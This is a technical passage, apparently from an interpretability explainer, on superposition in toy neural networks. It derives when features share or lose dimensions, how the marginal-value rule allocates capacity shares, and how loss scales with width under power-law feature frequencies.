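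Bal also warns that the capacity share does not distinguish a dropped feature from a stored one, and gives an example in which a vector about a millionth of the normal length has a share of 1. This happens because Bal's formula is missing a normalisation. Under the definition of $C_i$ used here, that vector has a share of about 2 × 10⁻¹². It still helps to check the lengths of the vectors, since a small share can also mean that a feature is well represented but has many neighbours. For example, if 160 equal features fill 20 dimensions, none can have a share above 1/8.

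### The boundary between dropping and pairing

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension. The first feature had an importance of 1, the second had an importance r between 0.1 and 10, and both had the same frequency p, between 0.01 and 1. They trained ten networks at each setting, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. On a plot of r against p, the results formed three regions. The network represented only the first feature in one region and only the second in another. In the third, at low p, the two features shared the dimension.

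Comparing the losses of three fixed solutions gives the boundaries. Here r is at most 1, so if the network must drop a feature, it drops the second. An active feature's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

If the network drops the second feature, the best it can do is to output that feature's average value, p/2, using the bias. The remaining error is the feature's variance. Its mean square is p/3, so the loss is

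$$L_{\text{drop}} = r\left(\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}\right)$$

Now store the two features as an antipodal pair, with weights 1 and −1 and no bias. The outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. Errors again arise only when both features are active. The larger value then comes out too small by the amount of the smaller one, and the smaller value comes out as zero. Each output is therefore wrong by $\min(x_1, x_2)$, whose mean square is 1/6. Both features are active with probability p², so

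$$L_{\text{pair}} = \frac{p^2(1+r)}{6}$$

Setting $L_{\text{pair}} < L_{\text{drop}}$ and dividing by p gives

$$p < \frac{4r}{2+5r}$$

For equally important features, sharing gives a lower loss when p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. If the second feature is a tenth as important, p has to be below 0.16, and if it is a hundredth as important, below about 0.02. The threshold falls because sharing causes errors in both features. A less important second feature brings a smaller gain, but the error it causes in the first feature still adds p²/6 to the loss.

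If r is above 1, the features swap roles and the condition becomes p < 4/(2r + 5). The three regions meet at r = 1 and p = 4/7. Crossing a boundary changes the best weights abruptly, because one solution's loss drops below another's while their weights are still very different. Elhage and colleagues call this a first-order phase change, a term from physics for transitions like the freezing of water.

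Without the bias, dropping the second feature would add rp/3 to the loss, and an equally important feature would be worth pairing at every p below 1. With the bias, dropping a frequent feature is tolerable because the network can output the feature's average value, which is a fair guess.

In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved the two-feature network without biases and found another solution, which he called the "confused feature" regime. Both weights are about 0.71 with the same sign, so each output is the average of the two inputs. This happens when both features are frequent and important, even if they are independent. It works because averaging two similar features gives each output the right mean, which would otherwise require a bias. For r = 1, its loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as dropping one feature and using the best bias.

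The calculated boundary is only approximate for trained networks. Shi and colleagues point out that the calculation compares a few selected solutions, while the experimental diagram shows the solutions that training reached. A trained network can also adjust the lengths of its vectors. If the two vectors of a pair can lengthen together, the boundary at r = 1 moves from 0.571 to 0.582. McGrath found that the best weights change smoothly in places, which explains a blurred patch where the three regions meet. In some settings the loss had two minima, so training could settle in the worse one.

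Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reproduced the diagrams and found that they looked quite different with other activation functions. In another replication, Bal found that too little training can look like superposition. Twenty equal features in 20 dimensions have no need to share dimensions, but at p = 0.01 about 82% of them overlapped after 1,500 training steps, and none did after 8,000.

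### Why sharing starts low on the list

The two-feature calculation also explains the order in which features start to share dimensions in larger networks. With three features in two dimensions, the network can pair any two in one dimension and give the third its own. The loss from a pair is p²/6 times the sum of its two importances, so it is lowest when the two least important features are paired. Elhage and colleagues' diagram for this case includes a region where the third feature has its own dimension while the other two share.

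The same reasoning works for 20 features in five dimensions with $I_i = 0.7^i$, if each dimension can hold either one feature or an antipodal pair. The total loss from the pairs depends only on which features are in them, not on how they are matched. To store one more feature, the network therefore has to add both the new feature and the least important feature that still has its own dimension to the paired group. This lowers the total loss when $p$ is below the two-feature boundary for those two importances.

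| Features that start to share | Ratio of their importances | Sharing pays when p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5th and 6th | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 4th and 7th | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| 3rd and 8th | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 2nd and 9th | 0.082 | 0.14 |
| 1st and 10th | 0.040 | 0.073 |

Sharing thus begins around the fifth feature, where a network without superposition would stop representing features, and spreads up and down the list. The top feature does not share its dimension until p is about 0.07. This order matches the experiments, but the exact values are less reliable because trained networks also use arrangements other than pairs.

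The simplification does not fully describe Bal's network, which held 22 features in eight dimensions. Pairs alone would allow only 16. If the two top pairs had their dimensions to themselves, the other 18 stored features had to fit into six dimensions, or three to a dimension. The calculation does correctly predict that the top feature shares. For $I_i = 0.9^i$ and eight dimensions, it should share at any p below about 0.27, and Bal's p was 0.05. The calculation also explains the odd partners (first with sixth, second with ninth), since the choice of partner within the shared group does not affect the loss.

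Whether a wider network would share less depends on the shape of the importance curve. Elhage and colleagues expect any given feature to get its own neuron in a large enough model, unless the curve is flat, but they also think arbitrarily large models may keep a large fraction of their features in superposition. The pairs-only calculation is consistent with both statements. At p = 0.05 and $I_i = 0.9^i$, at most 17 dimensions are worth sharing however wide the network is, so a network with 100 dimensions would have 83 dedicated ones. If importance instead falls as 1/i, about 95% of dimensions are worth sharing at every width. The remaining 5% or so are dedicated to the most important features, so more features get their own dimension as the network widens.

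### Does rarity act like unimportance?

The experiments so far lowered p for all features together. To see what happens when a single feature is rarer than the rest, start with the inputs on which exactly one feature is active. These dominate when features are rare. For a feature value of 1, and with each feature's frequency included, their contribution to the loss is roughly

$$\sum_i p_i I_i \bigl(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2 + b_i)\bigr)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} p_j I_i \, \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j + b_i)^2$$

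This is Elhage and colleagues' formula with unequal frequencies. The first sum is the error in reading out the active feature, and the second is the noise in the readouts of inactive features. The gain from representing feature i is proportional to $I_i p_i$. The noise that feature j adds to the readout of feature i is proportional to $I_i p_j$, and the noise that feature i adds to the readout of feature j is proportional to $p_i I_j$.

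Suppose that all features start out equal, and then feature i becomes k times rarer or k times less important.

| | k times rarer | k times less important |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from representing i | divided by k | divided by k |
| Noise i suffers | unchanged | divided by k |
| Noise i imposes | divided by k | unchanged |

Rarity makes a feature less worth representing because the benefit shrinks while the noise from other features stays the same. A detector for Welsh text, for example, is rarely useful, but other features can activate it at any time. Unimportant features are also less worth representing, because they add noise to more important ones. Errors in a quotation-mark feature do little harm, but the feature can disturb more important features whenever it is active.

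The two columns have the same total. With all biases at zero, the formula gives exactly the same loss for a feature that is k times rarer as for one that is k times less important. If only one-feature inputs mattered, a theory could use frequency and importance interchangeably.

Frequency is not equivalent to importance for antipodal pairs, because the ReLU removes all the noise on inputs where only one feature of the pair is active. The remaining errors come from inputs where both features are active, and these errors depend on frequency and importance in different ways.

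### A rare feature can be cheap to keep

Repeat the two-feature calculation with frequencies $p_1$ and $p_2$, and let r be the importance of feature 2 relative to feature 1. Dropping feature 2 costs $r(p_2/3 - p_2^2/4)$, and the pair costs $(1+r)p_1p_2/6$. Sharing wins when

$$p_1 < \frac{r(4 - 3p_2)}{2(1+r)}$$

In the simpler example with features of value 0 or 1, $p_2$ cancelled out. Here the bias leaves a small dependence on $p_2$ that favours rare features. If $p_2$ is small, the output for feature 2 is almost always zero, so a constant guess gains little. For equally important features, the condition becomes $p_1 < 1 - 3p_2/4$, so a sufficiently rare feature is worth pairing with almost any partner that is not always active.

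Making feature 2 a thousand times rarer reduces its value as much as making it a thousand times less important, but the two changes affect sharing differently. In this example, the two features start out equal, each active on half of all inputs. If feature 2 becomes a thousand times rarer, sharing a dimension produces half the loss of dropping feature 2. If it instead becomes a thousand times less important, sharing produces about 400 times the loss of dropping it, and would produce less loss only if p, the probability that each feature is active, were below 0.002.

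The same is true when features differ in both frequency and importance, as the quotation-mark feature (frequency 0.5, importance 0.01) and the Welsh feature (frequency 0.0005, importance 10) do. In this example, each competes for a place opposite a feature with frequency 0.1 and importance 1.

| | Loss if dropped | Loss if paired |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | 0.0010 | 0.0084 |
| Welsh | 0.0017 | 0.00009 |

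The network should drop the quotation-mark feature and store the Welsh one, although frequency times importance would rank them equally. Frequency alone would wrongly rank the quotation-mark feature higher.

Guo and colleagues use a similar argument to show that a network with only dedicated features can always do better. Suppose the first m features each have their own dimension, and the network adds feature m + 1 opposite feature m. The gain is roughly proportional to $p_{m+1}$, and the added loss is proportional to the probability that both features are active, which is $p_m p_{m+1}$ if they are independent. The ratio of added loss to gain is then about $p_m$, the frequency of feature m, however rare the new feature is.

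This depends on the features being independent. In general, there must be only a small chance that feature 1 is active when feature 2 is. A feature for golden retrievers might be active only when a feature for dogs is active too. That chance is then 1, and if the rare feature is no more important than the common one, pairing the two never helps, however rare golden retrievers are. The network would have to pair the rare feature with a different one.

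Elhage and colleagues saw features pair up this way in trained networks. They trained a network with two dimensions on four features, in two sets of two. The network put the features in a set at right angles to each other if they were always active together, and in opposite directions if they were never active together.

### When opposite directions run out

A network with m dimensions can place at most 2m features so that no two of their vectors have a positive dot product. It reaches this limit by putting one feature at each end of m perpendicular lines. If it stores more than 2m features, some active features must raise the readouts of others even when nothing else is active, and rarity becomes a much more serious disadvantage.

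Elhage and colleagues stored five equally important features in two dimensions, one more than two antipodal pairs can hold. When all five had a frequency of 0.05, the best solution was a regular pentagon. They then varied the frequency of one feature. As it became more frequent, the other four moved away from it, and as it became rarer, they moved closer. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution changed abruptly. The network dropped the rare feature and arranged the other four as two antipodal pairs.

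In the two-pair solution, each pair of equal features adds p²/3 to the loss, and dropping the fifth feature, which has frequency q, adds q/3 − q²/4. The total is about 0.018 at q = 0.05, nearly all of it from the dropped feature, and about 0.008 at q = 0.02. Making the fifth feature 2.5 times rarer therefore more than halves this solution's loss.

As the fifth feature becomes rarer, the pentagon's loss falls more slowly than the loss of two opposite pairs. Making room for the fifth feature moves the other four out of their opposite pairs, so they interfere with one another. That interference depends on their own frequencies, so it remains when the fifth feature becomes rarer. Below a certain frequency, the added interference outweighs the benefit of representing the fifth feature.

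In an uncrowded network with four features in two dimensions, the fourth feature can sit opposite one of the others. If the others have a frequency of 0.05, the two-feature formula implies that this arrangement is better than dropping the fourth feature, however rare it is. With a fifth feature, keeping the rare one is better only if it is at most about 2.5 times rarer than the others.

That figure is specific to this set-up. At a lower base frequency, inputs with two active features would matter less. These inputs probably raise the loss more for the pentagon than for the pairs, so the fifth feature could be even rarer before the network drops it. Training also did not easily move a network from one arrangement to the other. Elhage and colleagues had to train each network several times and keep the result with the lowest loss, so a single run could easily have differed from the best solution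 in which features it kept.

The experiment varied only frequency, but a feature 2.5 times less important would probably be close to the limit as well, because rarity and unimportance have the same effect on the one-feature loss when biases are zero. The match may not be exact, because the pentagon uses biases, and they help a rare feature more than an unimportant one. A negative bias on a rare feature can filter out the noise it receives, and this distorts its signal only on the few inputs where the feature is active. An unimportant feature adds noise to other features, and filtering out that noise distorts their more important signals.

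Large networks probably resemble the pentagon more than the single pair, since superposition theory usually assumes far more than twice as many features as dimensions. Guo and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 equally important features with power-law frequencies. When the networks lacked room for all the features, they were more likely to represent the more frequent ones. This supports Liu and colleagues' choice to treat frequency rank as importance rank, at least when errors on all features carry the same weight. If importance also varies, frequency rank can put features in the wrong order, as it did for Welsh and the quotation marks.

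## What decides whether a feature gets a whole dimension, a share or none?

The shares of all features add up to at most the number of dimensions, so giving one feature more capacity can leave less for others. In the theory of Scherlis and colleagues, the best network gives a feature more capacity as long as this lowers the loss more than using that capacity elsewhere would. A feature gets a whole dimension if even the last bit of it lowers the loss at least as much as it would elsewhere, and nothing if even the first bit would lower the loss more elsewhere. For one simple network, the theory gives the exact shares, which depend on each feature's importance and kurtosis. Kurtosis is higher for features that are usually inactive.

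### What a share measures

As a reminder, the capacity share is a feature's squared overlap with itself, divided by its total squared overlap with all features (itself included):

$$C_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^4}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

If two vectors of length 1 in a plane are at right angles, each has a share of 1. At 60 degrees, each has a share of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The shares then total 1.6 out of 2, so the network wastes 0.4 of a dimension.

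If features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the share $C_i$ is also the fraction of feature i's variance that a linear readout along $W_i$ explains. For an antipodal pair that fraction is 1/2, although a ReLU readout can do far better. Shi and colleagues stress that the share describes geometry and does not measure accuracy or whether a network uses a feature.

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give a short proof that the shares add up to at most m. Let $F = \sum_j W_j W_j^T$, an m-by-m matrix, and suppose the feature vectors span all m dimensions, so that F has an inverse. The denominator of $C_i$ is then $W_i^T F W_i$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

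$$\|W_i\|^4 \le (W_i^T F W_i)(W_i^T F^{-1} W_i)$$

Dividing both sides by the denominator gives $C_i \le W_i^T F^{-1} W_i$. The right-hand side is called the leverage score, and Guo and colleagues use it in place of $C_i$ for very large networks. The leverage scores of all features add up to the trace of $F^{-1}F$. Since $F^{-1}F$ is the m-by-m identity matrix, the total is m.

Scherlis and colleagues worked out when the features' shares add up to the full number of dimensions, which is the limit. The features must fall into groups that occupy mutually orthogonal subspaces, and each group must spread evenly over the directions of its own subspace. An antipodal pair fills one dimension (1/2 + 1/2), and a regular pentagon fills two (five shares of 2/5). Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy ReLU networks on 1,024 features, with widths from 16 to 512. The shares added up to approximately the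 width throughout, falling slightly short when features were very rare. All features in that sweep were equal, so it is weaker evidence about unequal ones.

### The marginal-value rule

Let $L(C_1, \dots, C_n)$ be the lowest loss a network can reach when each feature $i$ has share $C_i$. The marginal value of capacity for feature $i$ is $-\partial L / \partial C_i$, the rate at which the loss falls as the feature's share grows.

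At the best allocation, all shared features have the same marginal value, μ. If two of them differed, moving a little capacity from the one with the lower value to the one with the higher value would reduce the loss. A dedicated feature can have a marginal value above μ because its share cannot rise above 1, and a dropped feature can have one below μ because it has no capacity to give up.

| Share of feature i | Marginal value of its capacity |
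|---|---|
| 0 (dropped) | μ or less |
| between 0 and 1 (shared) | exactly μ |
| 1 (dedicated) | μ or more |

This explains why so many features in toy models have a share of exactly 0 or 1, which Scherlis and colleagues call pinning. The argument requires only that extra capacity never raises the loss and that every set of shares between 0 and 1 that adds up to m can be produced by some matrix W. Scherlis and colleagues proved the second condition for $C_i$, and the rule would hold for any measure of capacity that meets both.

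Whether features share dimensions depends on how the marginal value of capacity changes as a feature's share grows. With diminishing returns, the first tenth of a dimension is worth more to a feature than the last tenth, so spreading capacity over several features can be better. With increasing returns, each addition to a feature's share is worth more than the one before. If two features shared a dimension, moving capacity from one to the other would make the next move even more beneficial, until one of them had a share of 0 or 1. Because the width is a whole number, every feature then gets either a whole dimension or none.

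### A network that can be solved exactly

To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues used a network that computes something from its features instead of storing them. The correct output is a single number,

$$y = \sum_i v_i x_i^2$$

The coefficient $v_i$ acts as the importance of feature i. It multiplies the feature in the target rather than weighting the error, so a given proportional error on feature i adds a loss proportional to $v_i^2$. Each of the network's m neurons squares a weighted sum of the inputs, and the network adds up these squares and a bias. It could compute the target exactly if it had one neuron per feature. With fewer neurons, it can mix features in a neuron, but this introduces unwanted terms, such as the $2x_1x_2$ in $(x_1 + x_2)^2$.

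The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and all have the same kurtosis k, which is the average of $x_i^4$. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for a variable that is usually zero and occasionally large. With the best bias, the expected squared error is

$$L = (k-1)\sum_i (n_i - v_i)^2 + 2\sum_{i \neq j} (W_i \cdot W_j)^2$$

where $n_i = \|W_i\|^2$. The first sum is the error in the strength of each feature, and the second comes from the unwanted products. A higher kurtosis increases the weight of the first sum only, so it makes dropping a feature more costly relative to overlap.

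With one neuron and two features that each have $v_i = 1$, dropping one feature gives a loss of k − 1. Mixing them at full strength gives a loss of 4, which is lower if k is above 5. The network can reduce this loss by shortening both vectors, which shrinks the unwanted product but slightly underestimates each feature. At the best lengths, the loss is 4(k − 1)/(k + 1), so sharing the neuron gives a lower loss than dropping a feature whenever k is above 3.

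The same threshold holds in general. By the definition of $C_i$, the overlaps of feature i with the others add up to $n_i^2(1/C_i - 1)$, so the loss splits into one term per feature:

$$L = \sum_i \left[(k-1)(n_i - v_i)^2 + 2n_i^2\left(\frac{1}{C_i} - 1\right)\right]$$

Choosing the best $n_i$ for a given share and then differentiating gives the marginal value:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i} = \frac{2n_i^2}{C_i^2} = 2\left(\frac{(k-1)\,v_i}{(k-3)\,C_i + 2}\right)^2$$

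Returns to a larger share diminish if the kurtosis k is above 3, because the denominator grows with the share, and increase if k is below 3. At k = 3 they are constant, and the loss is twice the squared distance between $W^TW$ and the diagonal matrix of importances, so the best solution keeps the m largest entries, as principal component analysis would. When k is 3 or less, the network therefore gives each of the m most important features a whole dimension and drops the rest.

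For k above 3, setting the marginal values of all shared features equal means giving them the same ratio $n_i/C_i$. Call this ratio λ. (Scherlis and colleagues also write λ for the general threshold μ, but in this model μ is 2λ².) Solving for the share gives

$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3}$$

with any result below 0 replaced by 0 and any result above 1 replaced by 1. The value of λ is whatever makes the shares add up to m. A feature is dedicated if $v_i$ is at least λ, and the network drops it if $v_i$ is at most 2λ/(k − 1). The importances of features that share can therefore differ by a factor of at most (k − 1)/2.

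### Twenty features in three dimensions

Suppose 20 features have importances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/20, and the network has three neurons. At k = 11, guess that the first feature is dedicated and that features 2 to 8 share the other two dimensions. Their importances add up to 1.718, so their shares add up to 2 when

$$\frac{10}{8}\cdot\frac{1.718}{\lambda} - 7 \cdot \frac{2}{8} = 2$$

which gives λ ≈ 0.573. The guess is consistent, because only the first importance is above 0.573 and only the last twelve are below 2λ/10 ≈ 0.115. At k = 101, the same method gives λ ≈ 1.077. That is above every importance, so no feature is dedicated, and the cutoff for dropping is about 0.022, so all 20 get a share.

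| Feature | Importance | Share, k = 3 or less | Share, k = 11 | Share, k = 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |

At k = 11, a feature gets capacity only while the marginal value of that capacity exceeds the threshold 2λ², which is about 0.66. The last increment of the first feature's dimension has a marginal value of 2.0, so the feature keeps the whole dimension. The first increment of capacity has a marginal value of 0.78 for feature 8, which gets some, and 0.62 for feature 9, which gets none.

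The best allocation with sharing has a loss 22% lower than giving the top three features a dimension each at a kurtosis of k = 11, and 80% lower at k = 101. The network starts to represent all 20 features when k reaches about 36, and the first feature loses its own dimension at about 58.

That last step depends on the width. As k grows without limit, shares become proportional to importance, capped at 1, and the first feature's share levels off at 0.83. With a fourth neuron, the first feature would keep its own dimension at any kurtosis. In this model, a feature that is important enough relative to the rest keeps its own dimension however rare all the features become.

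### From kurtosis to frequency

Suppose a feature is active with probability p and, when active, takes the value +1 or −1 with equal chance. Once the feature is rescaled to variance 1, its kurtosis is 1/p. The two cases in the table then correspond to features that are active on about 9% and 1% of inputs, and sharing begins when p falls below 1/3.

That point changes with the distribution of active values. If the values are spread evenly over a range centred on zero, the kurtosis is 9/(5p), and sharing begins below p = 0.6. If they are normally distributed, the kurtosis is 3/p, and features share if they are ever inactive. Kurtosis depends on both how often a feature is active and how much its strength varies, so frequency alone does not determine whether features share.

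The example varies importance but gives all features the same frequency, because the published solution uses one kurtosis value for all features. The solution also rescales every feature to variance 1, which would enlarge rare features if frequencies differed. For example, a feature that takes the values ±1 on one input in 10,000 must be multiplied by 100 to reach variance 1. Using the solution for unequal frequencies requires undoing this rescaling.

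The derivation still works if each feature has its own kurtosis $k_i$, as long as all are above 3. Let the features take the values ±1 when active, and let $a_i$ be the amount that feature i adds to the target each time it is active. Rescaling to variance 1 gives $v_i = a_i p_i$ and $k_i = 1/p_i$. The network then drops feature i if

$$a_i(1 - p_i) \le 2\lambda$$

and the feature is dedicated if $a_i p_i$ is at least λ. For a rare feature, 1 − $p_i$ is almost 1, so its frequency has hardly any effect on whether the network drops it. If the network keeps a common feature, it also keeps every rarer feature that adds as much to the target per use. Frequency mainly affects the size of the share, which is roughly $p_i(a_i/\lambda - 2)$ for rare features.

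For example, take 20 features with equal $a_i$ and frequencies of 0.3, 0.15, 0.1 and so on down to 0.015, again in three dimensions. The most frequent feature is dedicated, the second has a share of 0.45 and the rarest has a share of 0.035. The network drops none of them. (These shares refer to the rescaled directions. The original formula for $C_i$ ignores frequency, so it counts an overlap with a rare feature as heavily as an overlap with a common one.)

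As in an antipodal pair, a rare feature is cheap to keep because the unwanted product $2x_1x_2$ is zero unless both features are active.

The published solution also assumes that features are independent, so it does not cover correlated features. If the golden retriever feature is active only when the dog feature is, and the dog feature is active on 1% of inputs, the penalty for a given overlap is 100 times as large as it would be if the two were independent.

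The quadratic network also has a single output rather than a separate readout for each feature, so it avoids the interference that led the pentagon network of Elhage and colleagues to drop its rare feature. The quadratic network's tolerance of rare features therefore probably does not carry over to crowded autoencoders.

### Other activation functions

Scherlis and colleagues tested how far the pattern extends beyond the square function. They trained networks with three neurons on six features, varying the sparsity and the importance of one feature relative to the other five. They then repeated this with ReLU and with GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, in place of the square in both the network and the target. The results followed the same general pattern for all three functions. As the one feature's importance rose, it jumped from having no dimension to having a whole one when features were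 frequent, but passed through a range of partial shares when they were rare.

They ran the same three functions in the Elhage autoencoder, with six features in three dimensions and in five. The broad pattern held, but the feature's share stayed close to 1/2 over a large region instead of rising smoothly with importance. With three dimensions, the feature could also share a dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. In the quadratic network with six features and three dimensions, it always has its own dimension once it is 2.5 times as important as each of the others. The experiments therefore support the rule's general picture for other activation functions, but the exact formula is specific to the quadratic network.

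The grouping of features explains the plateau at 1/2. In the quadratic network, all shared features form one large group, which can divide its dimensions in any proportions. The autoencoder tends to form many small groups, and the shares within each group must add up to a whole number. When Elhage and colleagues trained it on 400 equal features in 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at a few fractions, such as 1/2 for pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. A feature in a pair can gain capacity only by taking it from its partner or leaving the pair. Two features of somewhat different importance can therefore have the same share, which the smooth formula would not predict. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that small groups suit the autoencoder because each group can set the lengths of its vectors independently, whereas in one large group the shares fix all the relative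 lengths.

In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used capacity shares to measure overlap in small networks trained to evaluate logical formulas. Each clause, a group of four inputs that must all be true, counted as a feature. They split each neuron into several while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. With eight clauses, doubling the neurons from 8 to 16 raised accuracy from 78.7% to 99.4% when the split kept each clause's inputs together, and to 88.7% when the split was random. Capacity shares also rose. This fits the budget account, since doubling the neurons doubles the limit on total capacity. But all the clauses had the same form, so the experiment did not test how a network divides capacity among unequal features.

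## How does loss fall with width when feature frequencies follow a power law?

How loss falls with width depends on whether the network drops its rare features or represents them. If a network of width m gives each of its m most frequent features its own dimension and drops the rest, its loss is proportional to $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$, where α is the exponent of the frequency power law. This loss falls slowly for realistic values of α, and it stops following a power law when α is 1 or less. If the network instead represents every feature by letting them overlap, its loss is roughly proportional to 1/m for a wide range of α. Language models look more like the second case, although most of the direct evidence comes from their last layer.

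### Controlling superposition with weight decay

Both results come from *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, in which Liu and colleagues trained the standard toy model on features of equal importance and unequal frequency. Most of their networks had 1,000 features and widths from 10 to 100. Others had 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. They drew the value of each active feature uniformly from between 0 and 2.

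Liu and colleagues used weight decay to switch between weak and strong superposition on the same data. This common training technique shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a feature keeps its vector only if the data keep rebuilding it. The data do this less for rare features, and enough decay leaves only about m vectors of appreciable length. The reverse process, "weight growth", pushes the length of every vector towards 1, so even a feature that hardly ever occurs keeps a direction. They counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than 1/2.

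With this control, any difference between two networks trained on the same frequencies comes from superposition. The drawback is that the experimenter chooses the regime. Without this control, a network may drop features even when sharing is possible. Guo and colleagues found that the 1/m law holds only above a critical width.

### Weak superposition: the cost of dropped features

In weak superposition, the m represented features have a dimension each and cause no error. A dropped feature costs $p_i \langle v^2 \rangle$, apart from a small saving that the bias provides. The loss is therefore proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features:

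$$L \approx \langle v^2 \rangle \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} p_i$$

With $p_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, an integral approximates the sum:

$$\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} i^{-\alpha} \approx \frac{m^{1-\alpha} - n^{1-\alpha}}{\alpha - 1}$$

If α is above 1 and the list of features is long enough, the second term is negligible and the loss falls as $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$, so the width exponent (the power of 1/m in the loss) is α − 1. The quanta model predicts the same exponent if one reads "features" as "skills".

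At α = 1.2, the width exponent is 0.2. Doubling the width cuts the loss by about 13%, and halving the loss takes a network 32 times as wide.

At α = 1, the sum becomes the logarithm of n/m, so the loss does not fall with a fixed exponent. With a million features, going from 1,000 dimensions to 2,000 would cut the loss by 10%. If all features were equally frequent, the same step would cut it by only 0.1%, because the network would still drop 998,000 features. The loss therefore follows a power law only if the feature frequencies follow a fairly steep one.

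The second term can matter a lot in small experiments. With 1,000 features and α = 1.2, the summed frequency of the dropped features falls by a factor of about 2.5 between widths 10 and 100. A straight line through those two points on a log-log plot has a slope of about −0.41, twice as steep as the formula for a long list gives. Comparing a trained network's loss with the sum itself is therefore safer than comparing it with the formula. Liu and colleagues found that the sum described their weakly superposed networks well.

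### Strong superposition: the cost of overlap

When the network represents every feature, the loss comes from interference. The Welch bound, a geometric result from the theory of communication signals, shows how large the overlaps between feature vectors have to be.

Take n vectors of length 1 in m dimensions and write all their dot products in an n-by-n matrix. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues add up to n. At most m eigenvalues can be nonzero, because the vectors have only m dimensions to occupy. The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the m eigenvalues are equal. Each is then n/m, and their squares add up to n²/m. Subtracting the n diagonal entries and averaging over the remaining n(n − 1) gives

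$$\text{mean of } (W_i \cdot W_j)^2 \ge \frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}$$

The largest squared overlap cannot be below the mean, so the same bound applies to it. When n is much larger than m, the bound is close to 1/m. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, this means a typical overlap of about 1/64, or an angle of about 89 degrees.

Random directions come close to the bound, since their mean squared overlap in m dimensions is exactly 1/m. For 10,240 features in 1,024 dimensions, the bound is only 10% lower. Training can still help by changing which pairs of features overlap, but it can hardly reduce the mean squared overlap.

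The step from overlaps to loss is less exact. If the errors that other active features cause in the readout of feature i have random signs, their squares add up, and the expected squared interference is

$$\langle v^2 \rangle \sum_{j \neq i} p_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2 \approx \frac{\langle v^2 \rangle E}{m}$$

where E is the active count. The ReLU and the biases remove part of this interference, which changes the constant in front. Doubling the width still halves the variance of the interference, and to a first approximation it halves the loss.

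The frequencies enter this formula only through their sum. If every squared overlap is about 1/m, the loss doesn't depend on whether the interference comes from a few common features or many rare ones. This is why the width exponent stays near 1 for very different frequency distributions, including ones that are not power laws. Fits to the larger toy networks gave exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89.

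The argument assumes that the vectors spread roughly evenly over all directions, which is no longer the best arrangement when features are very unequal.

### When frequencies are very skewed

For steep frequency curves, the toy networks improved faster than 1/m. Liu and colleagues summarised their results with a simple rule:

$$\text{width exponent} \approx \max\{1,\ 2(\alpha-1)\}$$

The two parts are equal at α = 1.5. Below that value, the frequency curve has little effect on the exponent, but above it, loss falls faster with width when the curve is steeper.

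| α | Weak: exponent | Weak: loss removed by doubling width | Strong: exponent | Strong: loss removed by doubling width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | no power law | depends on n and m | 1 | 50% |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 13% | 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 29% | 1 | 50% |
| 2.0 | 1 | 50% | 2 | 75% |

The table shows how quickly loss falls as width grows, assuming there are many features. It does not show which network has the lower loss at a given width. A narrow network can have a higher loss if it represents every feature than if it drops most of them.

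The 2(α − 1) comes from an estimate of how many features a network can represent strongly. Vectors can reach the Welch bound with all their overlaps equal in size only if there are at most m(m + 1)/2 of them, or about m²/2. Suppose that the network represents about that many of its most frequent features well, and that the loss comes from the rest. The calculation is then the same as in weak superposition, with m²/2 in place of m:

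$$\sum_{i > m^2/2} p_i \propto (m^2)^{-(\alpha-1)} = m^{-2(\alpha-1)}$$

A layer with 4,096 dimensions would strongly represent about 8.4 million features instead of 4,096.

Liu and colleagues call the rule an observation, and the exponent 2(α − 1) for skewed frequencies is a conjecture. They do not derive how a trained network arranges its vectors when frequencies are very unequal, and neither does the estimate above. If interference among the strong features contributed 1/m to the loss and the neglected features added $m^{-2(\alpha-1)}$, the term that falls more slowly would dominate in wide networks. The exponent would then be the smaller of the two, but in the networks it was the larger.

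The larger number would make sense if training found the better of two arrangements. In the first, the network spreads all its features evenly, and the loss is about 1/m. In the second, it protects the m²/2 most frequent features so well that nearly all the loss comes from the others. The second arrangement has the lower loss in wide networks when α is above 1.5, but only if interference among the protected features falls faster than 1/m. That seems plausible when a few features account for most firings, since those few can have nearly orthogonal directions, but it needs a proof.

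The toy networks have only 1,000 features, which is a further reason for caution. At a width of about 45, m²/2 reaches 1,000, so no features lie beyond it in the wider networks. The estimate therefore cannot explain those networks' losses, even if the rule happens to fit them.

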